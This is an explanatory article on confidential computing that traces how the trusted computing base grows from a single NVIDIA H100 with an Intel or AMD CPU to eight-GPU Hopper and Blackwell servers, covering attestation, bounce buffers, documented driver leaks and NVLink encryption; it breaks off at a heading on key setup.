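# How the Trusted Computing Base Grows from One Confidential GPU to a Rack and a Training Cluster

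## What a trusted computing base is and how a training cluster is put together

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that lets a customer run software on somebody else's machine while keeping the machine's owner from reading or altering it. Encryption already protected data on disks and data crossing networks, and confidential computing extends protection to data that a processor is working on. Intel and AMD build it into their server CPUs, and NVIDIA has offered it in its data-center GPUs since the Hopper generation. In principle, a company can now train an AI model on rented hardware without showing the cloud operator the model or the data.

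That protection fails unless certain chips, firmware and software behave correctly. Together these are called the trusted computing base, or trusted base for short. It is already sizeable for one CPU and one GPU. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, joined by switches and network cards that run their own software, and schedulers and management servers direct the whole system. Whether each of these parts belongs to the trusted base depends mostly on where unencrypted data goes and who controls the keys.

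### Origins of the term

The idea of a trusted computing base comes from US military work on computers that people with different security clearances could share. A 1972 report for the Air Force by James P. Anderson's firm described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It had to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. In 1979 G. H. Nibaldi of MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, used the phrase "trusted computing base" in the title of a specification. The US Department of Defense (1985) then built its rating scheme for commercial computers around the concept. That standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, is commonly known as the Orange Book. The 1985 text replaced a first edition from 1983.

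The department defined the trusted base as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Designers had to draw the boundary so that nothing outside it needed to be trusted. The glossary entry adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In a training cluster, the equivalent parameters include which GPUs belong to which customer, so a switch that works correctly can still break the policy if its table is wrong.

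The term included large systems from the start. Many commercial products could not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze, but the department still wanted to rate them. A trusted base could therefore be anything from a compact security kernel to the entire computer.

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) gave a shorter definition that is better suited to machines on a network. They defined the trusted base as a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harm. By "without harm" they meant that a failure outside the base may deny access to someone entitled to it, but must never grant access to someone who is not. They called a system with this property "fail-secure".

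Both definitions come with a preference for small bases. In *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, Lampson (2006) advises, "Keep it small and simple." More code means more flaws, and any flaw inside the base can undo the protection. Reviewers also have a chance to read all the code if the base is small. The Department of Defense gave lower ratings to systems whose makers had added security afterwards, because the trusted base then spread over most of the machine and testing was the only source of evidence about it. The department observed that no test of something so complex is truly exhaustive.

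Modern GPUs are far from that ideal. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex, and hard for outsiders to inspect. Size is only a rough guide to risk, because a short program that nobody outside the vendor has read may deserve less confidence than a longer one that many people have read.

### Trusted and trustworthy

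In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, adopts these definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who is caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

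A vendor who calls a chip part of the trusted computing base is saying only that the customer relies on it. Evidence that the chip is trustworthy has to come from elsewhere, such as source code, outside audits or a record of failed attacks.

### Which property, and against whom

As the Department of Defense noted, a system is secure only with respect to a particular policy. The boundary of the trusted computing base therefore depends on that policy. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's main body on the subject, promises three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): data confidentiality (outsiders cannot view data in use), data integrity (outsiders cannot change that data) and code integrity (outsiders cannot change the program). A component may matter for one of these properties and not for another.

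The list deliberately leaves out availability. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares the threat models of four CPU designs, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and finds that all four treat denial of service against the protected virtual machine as out of scope. An operator who owns the building can hardly be prevented from denying service. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) concedes that a malicious host can cut off a customer's network access or disconnect power to the GPU. The customer relies on the power supply to finish the run, but an attacker who can only use it to switch things off does not learn the weights.

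A trusted computing base depends on the attacker as much as on the property being protected. The Confidential Computing Consortium's scope includes attacks by the host's operating system and firmware, and basic physical attacks such as monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes long, invasive laboratory work on the chip and sabotage of the CPU during manufacture. If a copper trace carries plaintext between two chips, an attacker who has only taken over the host's software may have no way to reach it, but a technician with a probe can read it directly. Anyone who says that a wire is "outside the trusted base" therefore has to specify the attacker.

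### A test for membership

In most cases, a part belongs to the trusted computing base if a malicious version of it could read or alter plaintext, or cause secrets to be released to the wrong place, without being detected.

"Malicious" here means that an attacker controls the part completely, whether by replacing its firmware or by building it that way. The clause about secrets covers parts that never touch the data, such as a service that decides which machine receives a decryption key. If a receiver detects altered data before using it, the alteration causes only a delay. Detecting that someone has read the weights does not undo the leak, so to protect confidentiality, detection has to happen before the part receives the secret.

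If a network cable between two machines carries plaintext, an attacker who splices a device into it can copy or rewrite everything sent over it, so the cable is in the trusted base for both confidentiality and integrity. Encryption alone removes the cable from the base for confidentiality but not for integrity, because the attacker can still flip bits in the ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that such changes can introduce errors that go unnoticed.

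Authenticated encryption removes the cable from the trusted computing base for both confidentiality and integrity. In AES-GCM, the scheme NVIDIA uses between CPU and GPU, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and if the two tags differ, decryption fails with an error. Resending an old message also fails, because both ends count messages and use the count in the encryption, and the receiver's own count has advanced by the time the copy arrives. An attacker on the cable can still cut or delay the traffic and observe its timing and volume, which may reveal something about the job.

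Lampson and colleagues had made the same point about signed messages, which can be stored and sent outside the trusted base. With an encrypted cable, the trusted base includes the keys and encryption engines at both ends, and whatever process decided that these two machines should share a key. If that process picked an impostor, the cable will carry the secrets to the impostor intact.

### Confidential virtual machines, measurement and attestation

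A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software, and cloud operators run many of them on one physical server. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential VM, the CPU encrypts and isolates that memory so that the host, including the hypervisor, cannot read it, using Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or a similar feature. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that designers usually exclude the host from the trusted base because its software gives attackers a large target, not because they presume operators are hostile. The trusted base still includes the customer's own operating system and programs, the CPU, and the small security manager that stands between the VM and the platform.

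The host still has considerable power over the VM. It creates the VM and loads its firmware, kernel and start-up settings. It also carries traffic between the VM and devices, and can supply a false time or poor randomness. The customer therefore needs a way to check remotely what the host actually started.

The check starts with firmware, the software stored on or loaded into a device's own processors. The device's maker usually supplies and signs it. A root of trust is the hardware and unchangeable code that hold the device's identity key and check the first firmware to load. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the key is in fuses on the chip, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, recorded at start-up. Changing a single byte of what was hashed changes the hash.

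In attestation, as the Confidential Computing Consortium describes it, a remote party sends the machine a fresh challenge. The machine's trusted hardware gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The remote party checks the signature, confirms that the reply contains its challenge (otherwise the machine could send an old report) and compares the measurements with reference values, a list of acceptable hashes that the vendor usually publishes. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that sets internet protocols, the machine is the attester, its signed report is evidence and the party that checks the report is the verifier. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result, typically by releasing a key.

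The verifier is in the trusted base under the membership test, even though it may run in another building. A malicious verifier could approve the wrong machine, which would then receive the keys.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not count encrypted memory without this step as confidential computing, since nothing would then withhold data from a misconfigured or compromised server. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also wants decryption cryptographically tied to attestation, but it adds that mature software for doing so is still lacking and that ensuring the integrity of the whole trusted base takes deep expertise. A matching hash shows only that the expected firmware loaded, and that firmware may still have flaws.

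### The cluster from the inside out

The smallest unit of a training cluster is a CPU and a GPU. The CPU runs the operating system, fetches data and sends work to the GPU over a PCIe link. The GPU does the arithmetic on data held in its own memory. In the simplest confidential setup, one confidential VM has one GPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.

A common training server holds eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's Hopper design, four NVSwitch chips connect them over NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. In the eight-GPU confidential mode, all eight belong to a single confidential VM. The server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own network connection. Technicians can use the BMC to restart the server or update its firmware.

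Newer designs extend NVLink across a rack. NVIDIA lists 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, nine NVLink switches, 144 ConnectX-9 network ports and 18 BlueField-4 data processing units (DPUs) in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. DPUs are network cards with their own processors and operating system. NVIDIA calls the rack its first rack-scale confidential computing platform and says the protection spans the CPU, GPU and NVLink domains. It does not include the rack's network cards and DPUs in that claim.

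NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a cluster of eight racks of the preceding GB200 generation, with 576 GPUs in all. NVLink gives GPUs in the same rack direct access to each other's memory, and InfiniBand, a separate network common in supercomputers, carries GPU traffic between racks.

In the NVIDIA (2026) design for clusters of eight-GPU Rubin servers, each server has eight InfiniBand connections for computation. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* also describes a separate Ethernet network with one segment for storage, one for routine control and management, and one "out-of-band" segment for managing hardware. Out-of-band management works through the BMCs, so it can reach a server whose main operating system is down. A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, determines which machines run each job and with what settings. The membership test applies to the scheduler even if it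 never handles model weights.

A training run has five main things to protect, and they travel by different routes.

| Asset | What it is | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | GPU memory; other GPUs, if the model is split; storage, in saved checkpoints |
| Training data | The text, images or other examples | From storage through the CPU to the GPU |
| Code and settings | The training program and its configuration | From storage or a software registry into the VM |
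| Gradients | The corrections to the weights computed from each batch of examples | Between GPUs, usually at every training step |
| Optimizer state | Running statistics the training algorithm keeps for each weight | GPU memory; storage, in saved checkpoints |

The obvious risk to weights and data is theft, and the obvious risk to code is alteration, since a changed program could copy out everything else. Gradients face both risks, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from them and an attacker who alters them alters the model. They are also the hardest of the five to keep in one place. A run on a single GPU doesn't have to send them anywhere, but a run on hundreds of GPUs sends them through switches, network cards and cables for weeks. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2026 guide to adopting confidential computing does not cover specialized multi-server interactions.

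## The trusted base of one confidential GPU

Every larger system adds to the trusted computing base of one confidential VM and one GPU. NVIDIA's H100, the Hopper GPU that introduced confidential mode in 2023, is a good baseline because outside researchers have examined it closely.

### The CPU and the software in the VM

On an Intel server, the customer relies on the processor and several layers of Intel firmware. The TDX module manages security between the confidential VM and the host, and two loaders check and install it. During a microcode update, a routine called MCHECK verifies that the platform's protected memory and processor features are set up correctly. A small isolated program, the quoting enclave, signs the report sent to a remote verifier.

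Outsiders can read some of this code. Intel publishes the source of the TDX module so that users can rebuild the official binary (Intel, *tdx-module* repository). Google (2023) noted that the published code leaves out low-level parts such as microcode.

Even one CPU's trusted base keeps growing. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) counted 34,862 more lines of code in version 1.5 of the TDX module than in version 1.0. The new features let operators move a running VM between servers and run VMs inside a confidential VM. The Google team, working with Intel, found one flaw that let a malicious host take over a confidential VM completely and four that leaked the module's memory. Intel has fixed all five. The team could not review MCHECK because its source was unavailable, and called it undocumented, closed and complex.

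On AMD servers, a separate security processor measures the VM's first firmware and attests to it. The cloud operator may add another layer. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes a small hypervisor that Microsoft's Azure runs inside the confidential VM, with more privileges than the customer's kernel. It provides a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that stores measurements and keys, so that standard Linux systems can run with few changes. This layer puts some of the operator's code back into the trusted base, although AMD's processor measures that code and the customer can check the measurement.

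The trusted base includes the VM's firmware, bootloader, kernel and applications, as well as NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver sets up the GPU and negotiates the encryption keys. A second driver, for unified virtual memory (UVM), moves pages of memory between the CPU and GPU. Applications use the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which has its own runtime library and user-mode driver. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel drivers with every release, and confidential mode works only with that open version. It does not publish the source of CUDA's runtime library or user-mode driver.

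All this software has to withstand a hostile host. Reshetova and Bilbao explain that Linux developers traditionally expected attacks from user programs and networks but trusted the hardware platform. A malicious host can send malformed data to the kernel through shared memory, device registers and interrupts. If a driver mishandles that data, the host may gain control of the kernel.

An attacker who takes over the VM needs no flaw in the GPU, because the VM holds the unencrypted data and has full rights to configure the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites eight works on security flaws in AMD's confidential VMs and four on flaws in Intel's.

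### The processors inside the GPU

Three small processors and a set of copy engines handle most of the security work inside an H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the next firmware to load. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and negotiates keys with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts data, verifies signed commands and erases memory that a job has released. The copy engines move data into and out of GPU memory and have their own encryption hardware.

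Most of the GPU's memory forms a "compute protected region" behind hardware firewalls. Data in this region is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on it. The engines that run the customer's program cannot write outside the region, so data leaves through other engines that can encrypt it first.

The three processors, the copy engines and their firmware all belong to the trusted base, but NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor handles attestation. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud assigned attestation to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer wrote that a part of the GSP signs the attestation messages. The customer has to trust all three processors in any case,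 but the conflicting accounts would make it harder for an auditor to find the code that handles the signing key.

Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University wrote *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* to fill gaps like this by experiment. They used a server with AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one H100 to a confidential VM. They tested two VMs, one with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and one with version 570. They added logging code to the open drivers and substituted a modified copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls. They read shared memory from the host's side, as an attacker would, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They could not look inside the GPU, so they inferred how its engines work from what goes in and out.

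### From reset to encrypted session

To turn on confidential mode, either the untrusted host's software or the BMC writes the setting to a memory chip attached to the GPU, and the host then resets the GPU. The host could leave the mode off or choose a developer mode that exposes performance counters. It doesn't have to be trusted with this choice, because the GPU's attestation report shows which mode is active. After the reset, GPU firmware erases the memory and any old keys, and sets up the firewall before it enables the PCIe link.

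The FSP starts from code fixed in the chip. Some boards also carry an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which starts earlier and controls the board's flash memory. In the forum thread, the NVIDIA engineer says that both the external chip and the FSP's fixed code authenticate the FSP's firmware. If both checks work, a malicious external chip could not get unsigned firmware past the FSP. It might still supply an old signed version with a known flaw, which the verifier would have to catch by checking the version in the attestation report. A cautious customer would still count the external chip as a trusted part, since outsiders cannot confirm how fully the FSP's own check protects against a malicious one.

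When the driver loads in the VM, it starts the GSP in several steps. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver sends the FSP a message containing the memory address of a small loader, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP checks the loader and runs it, and the loader then checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The driver places both programs in memory that the host can alter, but the FSP copies the loader and verifies its own copy, so later changes to the original have no effect.

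In the documentation, SEC2 plays no part in this sequence on either Hopper or Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell.

The driver and the GSP next set up encryption using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. A Diffie-Hellman exchange gives both ends the same secret without sending it over the link. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and the driver derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys because it uses separate keys for incoming and outgoing data and, in each direction, for kernel software and user programs. Stealing one key exposes only part of the traffic, but a compromised kernel-mode driver would expose all of it because it holds the secret used to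 derive every key.

### The firewall over the GPU's registers

A host normally controls a GPU through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of the device appear in the host's address space. The host can use them to read and change the GPU's settings and memory. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected memory, and a mechanism called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU disables JTAG, a common debugging port, and limits the baseboard management controller (BMC) to basic health information.

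Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The decoupler hides almost everything, and the hidden part is hard to study because a zero can mean either that a register is protected or that no register exists at that address. NVIDIA says that a few registers must stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not publicly documented most of them. The 1,042 remaining fields may be harmless, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what they do. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host could change.

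### Checking the GPU's identity and firmware

Before the customer's program may use the GPU, a verifier must confirm that the GPU is genuine and has acceptable firmware. It starts with a chain of five certificates, in which each key is used to sign the certificate for the next. The GPU supplies two, one for its permanent identity and one for the key that signs its reports. The driver supplies the other three, which identify the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a fake authority.

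The GPU derives its report-signing key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of particular firmware. The report contains 64 measurement records. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the measurements cover fuses that control debugging and other security settings, firmware stored on the board or loaded by the driver, and configuration such as the state of the PCIe firewall. They do not cover every register or all of the GPU's memory, because hashing and comparing all of it would be impractical.

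The verifier uses version information in the report to find NVIDIA's signed reference values, and it fails the GPU if any value does not match. If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state so that CUDA programs can run.

The "driver" measurements in this report do not cover the driver that runs in the VM. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver.

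A malicious driver could therefore copy the session keys while the GPU's report still passed every check. To catch it, the customer has to include the driver in the CPU's attestation. The developer suggested two Linux features for this: IMA, which measures files as the system uses them, and dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash.

So a verifier needs evidence from both chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on newer hardware: a remote party checks a signed TDX report together with the GPU's report. For Azure, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud propose that software in the VM add the GPU's measurements to the virtual TPM, so that a remote party receives both sets of measurements together.

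### The vendor services behind the check

Verifying a GPU depends on several services that NVIDIA operates. Its certificate authority certifies each GPU's identity. A revocation service reports whether NVIDIA has withdrawn a certificate, for example because someone stole the key. A service called RIM distributes the signed reference values. According to the IETF wiki, RIM has separate entries for GPU drivers, stored GPU firmware, network cards and switches.

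The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) can do the whole comparison for the customer. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes it as a cloud service that receives the GPU's evidence, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA runs it in an attested enclave. The company also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that NRAS checks, which a customer with a secret project may not want to disclose.

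NVIDIA also offers a local verifier that customers can run in their own VM. Using it removes NRAS from the trusted base, but the verifier still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and revocation checks. The host can't alter the reference values in transit without invalidating NVIDIA's signature, and blocking the connection only delays the job, provided that the verifier treats a missing response as a failure.

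NVIDIA's signing keys stay in the trusted base whichever verifier the customer chooses. Anyone who controlled those keys could approve malicious firmware and publish matching reference values. The customer depends similarly on Intel or AMD for the CPU. Intel describes a setup with two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority service for the CPU and NVIDIA's NRAS for the GPU. Each can detect problems in the evidence from its own maker's chip, but doesn't check the other chip.

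### Bounce buffers

The CPU blocks devices from accessing a confidential VM's private memory, so the GPU can't read training data directly from it. Instead, the data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the host and the GPU can all access.

To send a batch of data, software in the VM encrypts it in private memory and copies the result to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The copy engine encrypts results before sending them back through the buffer, and software in the VM decrypts them.

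This authenticated encryption keeps the host's memory, the hypervisor and the PCIe wires out of the trusted base for the data they carry, but the trusted base still includes the software that encrypts and decrypts that data.

That software must protect many kinds of traffic besides the training data, including commands, error reports and completion signals. Gu and colleagues argue that this complexity is risky because NVIDIA had to adapt older code one path at a time and could have missed something. Trusted I/O, which lets an approved device read private memory directly, would remove the need for bounce buffers.

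### Leaks on the H100's data paths

Gu and colleagues identified six types of path between the confidential VM and the H100. They found that five exposed information, ranging from minor timing clues to command details. They could not judge the sixth, CUDA.

The most detailed leak comes from the calls that the driver sends to the GSP to make the GPU perform management tasks. The driver encrypts the contents of each call, but the queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths remain in plaintext in shared memory, and a call's length can reveal its type. The researchers recorded these calls and interpreted them using the encodings of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer kit.

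An attacker first has to find the queues in a very large memory. The driver makes this easier than it should be by storing a table of their addresses whose first entry is the table's own address, so a host can scan memory page by page for a location that contains its own address. The researchers used the table to locate the queues from the hypervisor. They warn that a host could then change the queue positions to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls, but they do not report carrying out this attack.

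The timing of transfers between the driver and the GSP also leaks information. The team recorded 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that watches the timing could estimate a transfer's size, though not its contents.

Memory faults, which occur when a program uses an invalid address, leak less information. The GSP encrypts their details, but the host can see a counter advance when a new fault arrives. Faults are infrequent, and the researchers rate the risk as low.

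The other two leaks come from SEC2's command channels. While the UVM driver sets up its secure channels, SEC2's queue pointers are unprotected in shared memory. A host could try to redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 checks command signatures and should reject a forged list. The driver signs its commands to erase memory but does not encrypt them, so a host can watch the erasures but cannot alter the commands undetected. However, SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, and a host could tamper with the signal that an erasure has finished.

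None of these tests exposed model weights or training data, but they revealed information about the activity around the data and, in some cases, a way to interfere with it. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed queue information. Between the versions the team examined, NVIDIA had already introduced separate keys for erasure commands, so newer drivers may behave differently.

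The result for CUDA matters most to someone training a model, because that path carries the weights, the training data, the compiled GPU program, its arguments and launch settings, and the command queues that run it. The researchers saw the CUDA driver obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call OpenSSL's encryption functions. They could not follow the rest because the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver are closed source, and they label their account of how CUDA protects its data as speculation. They did not rate the path for confidentiality or integrity.

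### Parts, makers and code

Even the open part of NVIDIA's driver relies on closed code. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes a driver split between the CPU and the GSP, and NVIDIA supplies the GSP's portion only as binaries. The 62 MB of firmware covered several GPU generations, so one H100 does not run all of it.

For an H100 in a server with an Intel CPU, the main trusted parts are these:

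| Part | Maker | Code |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, microcode and MCHECK | Intel | Closed |
| TDX module and its loaders | Intel | Source published |
| Linux kernel and OpenSSL in the VM | Open-source projects | Open |
| Kernel-mode and UVM drivers | NVIDIA | Open |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | Closed |
| FSP, GSP, SEC2 and copy engines, with their firmware | NVIDIA | Closed |
| External root-of-trust chip, on some boards | Microchip | Status unclear |
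| Local GPU verifier, if used | NVIDIA | Open |
| Certificate, revocation, reference-value and remote verification services | NVIDIA | Run by NVIDIA |
| Training program | Customer | Customer's choice |

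## Switches between GPUs and what encryption changes

In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs send each other gradients through NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's Hopper servers leave that traffic in plaintext, so the switches belong to the trusted computing base. Its Blackwell servers encrypt the traffic, and NVIDIA says this removes the switches from the trusted computing base.

### Hopper's protected PCIe mode

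Hopper's first confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM and did not support direct communication between GPUs, which ruled it out for most large training runs. NVIDIA later added protected PCIe mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. In this mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to a single confidential VM. Data between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted and travels over PCIe through bounce buffers, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink.

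No other customer can use the switches at the same time. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, a guide to running confidential containers on Kubernetes, explains that the mode assigns them to one container's VM. The guide also rules out setting up only some of a server's GPUs for confidential work. Giving the whole server to one customer removes the risk that a switch will send that customer's gradients to someone else's GPU, but it doesn't protect against a switch that an attacker controls.

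NVIDIA therefore extended attestation to the switches when it released the mode. Its August 2025 release notes list a separate verifier program for protected PCIe (NVIDIA, 2025). The customer now must check twelve devices besides the CPU, and all twelve handle plaintext.

An NVSwitch can pass attestation and still have faulty firmware. According to the release notes, version 1.6.0 of the Hopper server firmware increased the risk that a GPU or NVSwitch would drop off the PCIe bus during a power cycle. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.7.0. The fault affected only availability, but a hash check would not have found it and could also miss a flaw that leaked data.

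### NVIDIA's reasons for leaving the links in plaintext

When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. It gave no figure for the improvement, and in the same announcement it told customers they did not have to trade performance for security.

NVIDIA was more direct on its developer forum. In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. NVIDIA said yes, and called the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security" made to meet customer demand.

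The reply also gave three reasons why such an attack would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an analyzer that can decode it. Inserting the analyzer would probably require modifying the circuit board. The modification might disturb the signal, and the customer might notice slower transfers or corrupted data.

These obstacles are serious for a technician with an hour alone in the server room, but they matter less to a well-funded attacker who can build or steal the equipment and practice on another server. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as devices inserted on PCIe and memory buses, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. The forum reply is in effect an argument for classing NVLink probes as sophisticated.

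None of this helps against a malicious switch, which needs no analyzer or changes to the board because the GPUs send it data it can already read.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting and decrypting NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware runs at or near the speed of the link.

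The feature reached customers some time after the chips did. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but according to that month's release notes, a confidential VM could still use only one. A forum user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not show up. A user later confirmed in the same thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with version 590 of the driver and full NVLink encryption. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed eight-GPU support for both B200 and B300 servers.

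Encryption still noticeably reduces performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid compared the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Direct transfers between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth, and the typical delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training on eight GPUs ran 10 to 13% slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs.

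They report a loss of about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, but their figures for the most common such operation, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, give a loss of nearly 16%. If encryption slows these operations this much even with dedicated hardware, it would probably have slowed them considerably more on Hopper, which lacks that hardware.

NVIDIA's guide says NVLink encryption "places the switches outside of the Trusted Computing Base". It still tells customers to assign every GPU and NVSwitch in a server to one VM. In this setup, encryption therefore has to protect a customer from a bad switch, but not from another customer on the same switch.

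### One gradient message

Suppose GPU 1 has computed gradients from its share of a batch, and GPU 5 needs to add them to its own. GPU 1 reads the gradients from its protected memory and sends them in packets, each with a header that gives its destination. A switch reads the header and forwards the packet to GPU 5, which writes the gradients into its memory.

A malicious switch in a Hopper server can read the gradients directly. It can copy them, but it needs a way to get the copy out of the server, possibly through its own PCIe connection. It can also change the numbers and recompute any ordinary error-checking code, so that GPU 5 receives a packet that looks valid. Gradients vary a lot from one batch to the next, so the customer might never notice a small, steady bias.

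A Blackwell GPU encrypts data before it leaves the chip, so the switch can't read it. The switch could still alter the data undetected unless the receiving GPU checks an authentication tag. AES-GCM combines such a tag with counter-mode encryption, in which flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit at a known position, so without the tag check, a switch could reverse the sign of every gradient without reading any of them, and the model would train in the wrong direction.

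| What the switch tries | Hopper, plaintext | Counter-mode encryption without tags | Encryption with tags and message counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the gradients | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Alter them | Succeeds | Can flip chosen bits | GPU 5 detects it |
| Replay an old packet | Succeeds | Delivers garbage | GPU 5 detects it |
| Send the packet to another GPU | That GPU can read it | Unreadable without the key | Detected if the tag or key is tied to the destination |
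| Drop the packet | Stalls the run or leaves old data in place | Same | Stalls the run |
| Delay the packet | Slows the run | Same | Same |
| Observe size and timing | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A switch that drops packets can corrupt the results of a run as well as stop it. A program on GPU 5 may wait for a short signal that the gradients from GPU 1 have arrived before it starts adding them. On Hopper, a malicious switch could discard the gradients, send GPU 1 a false acknowledgment and let the signal through. GPU 5 would then add whatever was already in its memory. If the GPUs count and authenticate their messages, GPU 5 can detect that messages are missing, and the switch cannot forge the acknowledgment.

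Whether a GPU detects a misrouted packet depends on what the authentication tag covers and which GPUs share a key. The header has to stay unencrypted so that the switch can route the packet, but AES-GCM can authenticate data that it does not encrypt. If the tag covers the destination, or if each pair of GPUs has its own key, a packet for GPU 5 will fail the check on GPU 6. If all eight GPUs share a key and the tag does not cover the destination, GPU 6 might accept the packet.

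Training repeats the same steps many times, so the size and timing of encrypted packets could reveal to anyone controlling a switch how long each step takes and perhaps how the customer has split the model among the GPUs. The weights would stay hidden.

NVIDIA has not made clear which kind of encryption Blackwell uses on NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs apply 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out, which would include authentication tags. But they also write that Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, so the first statement cannot be true of every path on every GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe NVLink traffic as protected against tampering, but they assumed this protection and measured only its overhead.

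AES-GCM is still the most likely choice, since NVIDIA already uses it between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's claim about the switches would hold for confidentiality with encryption alone, but it would hold for integrity only if tags and counters were also used.

### Who sets the keys

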